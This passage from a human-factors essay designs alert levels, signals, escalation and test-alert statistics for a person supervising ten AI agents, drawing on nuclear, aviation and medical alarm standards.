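In a nuclear control room, flashing shows that nobody has acknowledged an alarm yet. On a medical device, it shows how urgent the alarm is. The medical approach suits people who can watch the light for a few seconds, but not an overseer who only glances at it. If a medium-priority light is on for one second and then off for one second, an overseer who glances at it for 0.3 seconds will see what looks like a steady light 35% of the time and no light another 35%. Colour is a safer way to show urgency, with flashing or movement used to show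 that nobody has acknowledged the alert.

The NRC also recommends three to five flashes a second in its alarm criteria, but two or three in its general display criteria. The lower range is the better choice for an office screen because most of the higher range exceeds the web accessibility limit of three flashes in any second.

The FAA recommends speech for the most urgent warnings, because pilots can understand them without looking at another display. The NRC advises against using speech alone, since operators may face several alarms at once or have to remember a message until they can deal with it. Someone supervising ten agents has the same problems, so a spoken alert needs a written version that stays on the screen.

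The medical standard's preferred alarm sounds resemble the problem they signal. According to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, manufacturers can use their own sounds and still comply if these outperform the standard ones in a test that the standard describes.

Pilots can silence many alerts by pressing a lit switch, which could become a reflex. People readily click through approval prompts, so AI oversight is better suited to the NRC's condition that operators must be able to read the message before they acknowledge it.

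### Three levels for ten agents

Suppose a person supervises ten AI agents while writing reports. Industry guides consider one alert every ten minutes acceptable. At that rate, each agent could send only one every 100 minutes, so most problems the agents report should wait for a convenient moment.

The level of each alert can depend on how soon somebody has to respond and whether the harm can be undone:

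| Response needed | Harm can be undone | Harm can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Within five minutes | Soon | Now |
| After five minutes | Later | Soon |

Alert levels should not depend on the software's confidence. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* describes software that scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100, with a first alarm limit at 40 and a second at 70. Staff can judge from such a score how worried to be, but not how many minutes remain before a possible cardiac arrest.

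Before choosing a level, the software should hold the action if it safely can. Deleting customer records would then have no one-minute deadline, so the alert would be Soon. The Now level is for problems where waiting also does harm. For example, one agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new server when the copying starts to fail. Stopping halfway would lose new orders, but continuing might overwrite old ones, and the old server shuts down in five minutes.

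An asterisk marks choices in the design below that no study appears to have tested. The other choices have some support from experiments or established practice in other fields, but nobody has tested the whole design on people supervising AI agents.

| | Now | Soon | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A still strip within 15 degrees of the text being written | The same strip, below any Now alert | A list, with a count of its entries in the strip |
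| Visual signal | Steady red label beside a fast-moving white bar | Steady amber label beside a bar that moves slowly for ten seconds | Steady blue number |
| Sound | Rapid pulses and a spoken message, every ten seconds | One soft chime, delayed up to five minutes until the overseer stops typing* | None |
| On first look | The bar dims, but movement and sound continue until the overseer opens the message* | The bar stops moving and the label stays* | No change |
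| If nobody responds | A colleague gets the alert after one minute*, and a fallback runs at the deadline* | The agent waits and the signal repeats every 15 minutes*, or the alert becomes Now when five minutes remain* | The software keeps the old version, and a Soon alert appears if the list is still unread at the end of the day* |

The strip has to be on the screen the overseer is using, because 15 degrees is only about 19 cm at a viewing distance of 70 cm. It can show alerts for agents whose windows are much further away. FAA guidance compiled by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) allows some cockpit messages up to 35 degrees away if they come with a distinctive tone or a main alert within 15 degrees, and if pilots have evaluated them. Now and Soon alerts share a strip so that the overseer always knows where to look. The list of Later alerts can be elsewhere, because the overseer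 chooses when to open it.

**Visual signal.** Red and amber already have these meanings in cockpits and hospitals. The bar for a Now alert travels 12 mm at 48 mm per second, the fastest speed in the typing experiment, so it moves back and forth twice a second. The bar for a Soon alert moves more slowly, which Bartram and colleagues recommended as a compromise between noticeability and distraction. The FAA recommends that the most urgent warnings cover at least 2 square degrees, or about 3 square centimetres at this distance.

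The bar is white because flashing red carries an extra risk. According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, flashes of deep red can be dangerous even when the brightness hardly changes. Two of the guidelines it reviews count a colour as saturated red when

*R* ÷ (*R* + *G* + *B*) ≥ 0.8

where *R*, *G* and *B* are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Pure red scores 1. Adding enough green to bring it below 0.8 turns it orange, which people could confuse with amber. A steady red label beside a white bar avoids both problems.

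The bar for a Soon alert can have less contrast. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* recommends a contrast of 7 to 1 and a flash rate of 2 Hz for signals at the edge of a screen during long periods of work, and high contrast for critical alerts. At the 7 to 1 contrast, people noticed at least 90% of signals placed directly above, below or beside the centre, and this rate did not decline during the session. Those signals flashed, so the result may not apply fully to a moving bar.

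A Now alert uses sound because the overseer may be looking away, and it repeats because they may have left the room. A spoken message names the agent, since ten agents would need too many different tones. The FAA notes that studies generally support using fewer than ten tones, and the NRC recommends no more than three when only the pitch differs. The FAA also recommends letting a sound build up over 20 to 30 milliseconds so that it doesn't startle people.

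The chime for a Soon alert plays once, as the FAA recommends for cautions that need no continuous reminder. Pilots must know about a caution immediately, so delaying the chime departs from FAA practice. But an overseer whose agent is safely on hold can finish a step first, which should make their task easier to resume. Later alerts are silent because nobody needs to know about them immediately.

**First look.** The system could use a webcam or eye tracker to detect when the overseer looks at the bar, then dim it, since a strong signal can slow the reading of its message. A Now alert keeps moving and making sound until the overseer opens the message, because people can look at a signal without taking it in. A Soon alert can stop moving after a look, because the agent is waiting and the signal will repeat. If no camera is available, the system has to treat opening the message as the first look.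 Entries in the Later list don't change after a look, because a glance doesn't show that the overseer has reviewed them.

**No response.** The software should never treat silence as approval, because people miss alerts. Passing a Now alert to a colleague helps only if the colleague has time to deal with it:

latest time to alert a colleague = deadline − time to notice − time to judge

If the deadline is five minutes, and the colleague needs up to 30 seconds to notice the alert and two minutes to judge it, the alert has to go to the colleague within the first two and a half minutes. The design gives the first person one minute to respond before that happens. In the typing experiment, the slowest response to a bar moving at this speed took 12 seconds, so someone who hasn't responded after a minute has probably left or missed the alert. The original deletion notice would leave at most ten seconds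 for both people to notice it, so holding the deletion is much better.

The NRC similarly suggests a general alert when nobody at a workstation responds within a set time. It also advises that when several people can acknowledge an alarm, everyone who needs to know about it should still be told. With two overseers, both screens should show who has opened the message, or each person may assume that the other is dealing with it.

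If nobody responds before the deadline, the software runs a fallback that people chose in advance, such as closing the shop to new orders, which loses sales but doesn't destroy any records. The software waits until the deadline because most alerts about rare events are false. A Soon alert can wait as long as the agent can, and a Later alert can wait all day because the change is easy to undo using the old version.

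Two Now alerts may also arrive together. The FAA recommends playing one sound at a time, starting with the most urgent. The strip should show both messages, and the colleague should get the second alert immediately. Two alerts are harder to handle when the design takes over the whole screen. The air traffic specialists who tried the darkened radar screen told Imbert and colleagues that it would make double alerts difficult to manage.

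A faulty alert may need an off switch. Under the FAA's rule, pilots must not be able to operate such a switch by accident or habit, and the cockpit must clearly show when an alert is off. Similarly, a button that disables Now alerts should be in a settings menu, not on the alert itself, and the strip should show when they are off.

### Testing the alerts during real work

The FAA advises manufacturers to test alerts individually and in combination, in a realistic cockpit, with pilots of varied backgrounds. Its advice on evaluation covers workload, errors and confusion, but doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate or how many trials to run.

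A company could test the ten-agent design with unannounced alerts during real work. The software would display an invented problem with one of the agents, and the overseer's response would have no effect on that agent. After the overseer responded, the software would label the alert as a test. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Overseers should know that tests take place, but not when, and a real alert should cancel any test in progress.

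The software should record four results for each test:

- **Miss.** The time allowed for a Now alert is one minute, because a colleague then has to step in.
- **Response time.** The clock stops when the overseer opens the message.
- **Correct decision.** Some test alerts should describe harmless actions. Otherwise, an overseer who cancelled everything would get a perfect score.
- **Primary-task loss.** The software measures how long the overseer takes to resume writing and how many errors they make in the next ten minutes. It takes the same measurements after randomly chosen moments when no alert appears, which shows how much of the loss the alert caused.

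These results show which part of an alert to improve. Suppose overseers miss 2% of Now alerts and judge 80% of the rest correctly, so they handle about 78% of all Now alerts correctly (0.98 × 0.80). Preventing every miss would raise this only to 80%, so the designer should improve the message rather than the signal.

"Soon" alerts are common enough that the software can measure responses to real ones, so studying them doesn't require many tests. "Now" alerts are too rare to study this way.

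### How many test alerts are enough

In the radar experiment, three designs had no misses in 240 trials each. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of *p*. For 240 trials, *p* is about 1.25%, so a perfect score can't rule out one miss in every 80 alerts.

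The same equation gives the number of trials needed to support a stronger claim. One miss makes the requirement much larger:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A company has to choose the number of trials before it starts. If it keeps testing until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

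The calculation also assumes that each trial is independent, which is not true when the same people answer several alerts. Someone with poor peripheral vision or loud headphones may miss most alerts, while a colleague misses none. Eight alerts to one person therefore reveal less than one alert to each of eight people. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = (people × alerts each) ÷ (1 + (alerts each − 1) × *ρ*)

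Here *ρ* measures how similar one person's results are. At 0, a person's response to one alert says nothing about their response to the next. At 1, each person misses either every alert or none. The next table uses an invented value of 0.2 and assumes no misses:

| People | Alerts each | Total trials | Effective trials | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 100 | 3.0% |
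| 30 | 52 | 1,560 | 139 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 300 | just under 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | just under 1% |

The first row matches the size of the radar experiment. With this value of *ρ*, the experiment's perfect scores would be compatible with a miss rate of 3%. Testing the same 30 people every week for a year would hardly help, because the effective number could never exceed 150 (30 ÷ 0.2). To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, a company would need to test at least 60 people. With 100 people, it would need far fewer weeks of testing.

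The company can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no misses, because such a test doesn't show whether misses cluster in a few people. It would have to use an earlier test in which people did miss alerts, or assume the worst case, *ρ* = 1. In that case, the 240 radar trials would count as only 30, and a miss rate of 9.5% would still be possible.

### When tests make people expect alerts

Frequent tests can make an alert look better than it is. Suppose real Now alerts occur twice a year. Adding a weekly test would make them 27 times as common, and overseers would come to expect them. A recently tested overseer is like the pilots in the pooled simulator studies who had already met one abnormal event and missed far fewer of the later ones that appeared outside the cockpit.

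The cleanest remedy is to count only each person's first test alert, ideally after months without a real one. This also avoids the problem of repeated trials, but claiming a miss rate below 1% would then require 299 people. Few companies have that many overseers, so companies using the same alert software could combine their results.

A smaller company can vary the gap between tests at random, from a few days to several months, and compare the miss rates after short and long gaps. If overseers missed 1% of alerts after a week but 4% after three months, the weekly figure would understate the miss rate for alerts that come twice a year. The company should report the two figures separately, since an average would depend mostly on how often it chose to test.

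Another answer to the objection is to keep running the tests permanently. If expecting alerts helps people notice them, regular tests improve oversight as well as measure it. The results are then a fair estimate of everyday performance, as long as the tests continue at the same frequency.

The drawback is that 52 of the 54 Now alerts each year would be tests, so an overseer might start to treat every one as a drill. Testing monthly would only reduce that share from 96% to 86%. If overseers can't tell a test from a real alert until they have made their decision, they have a reason to take each one seriously, but that may not be enough. The company should therefore track correct decisions as well as misses from month to month. Overseers who keep opening test alerts quickly but judge them less accurately over time are probably treating them as drills.
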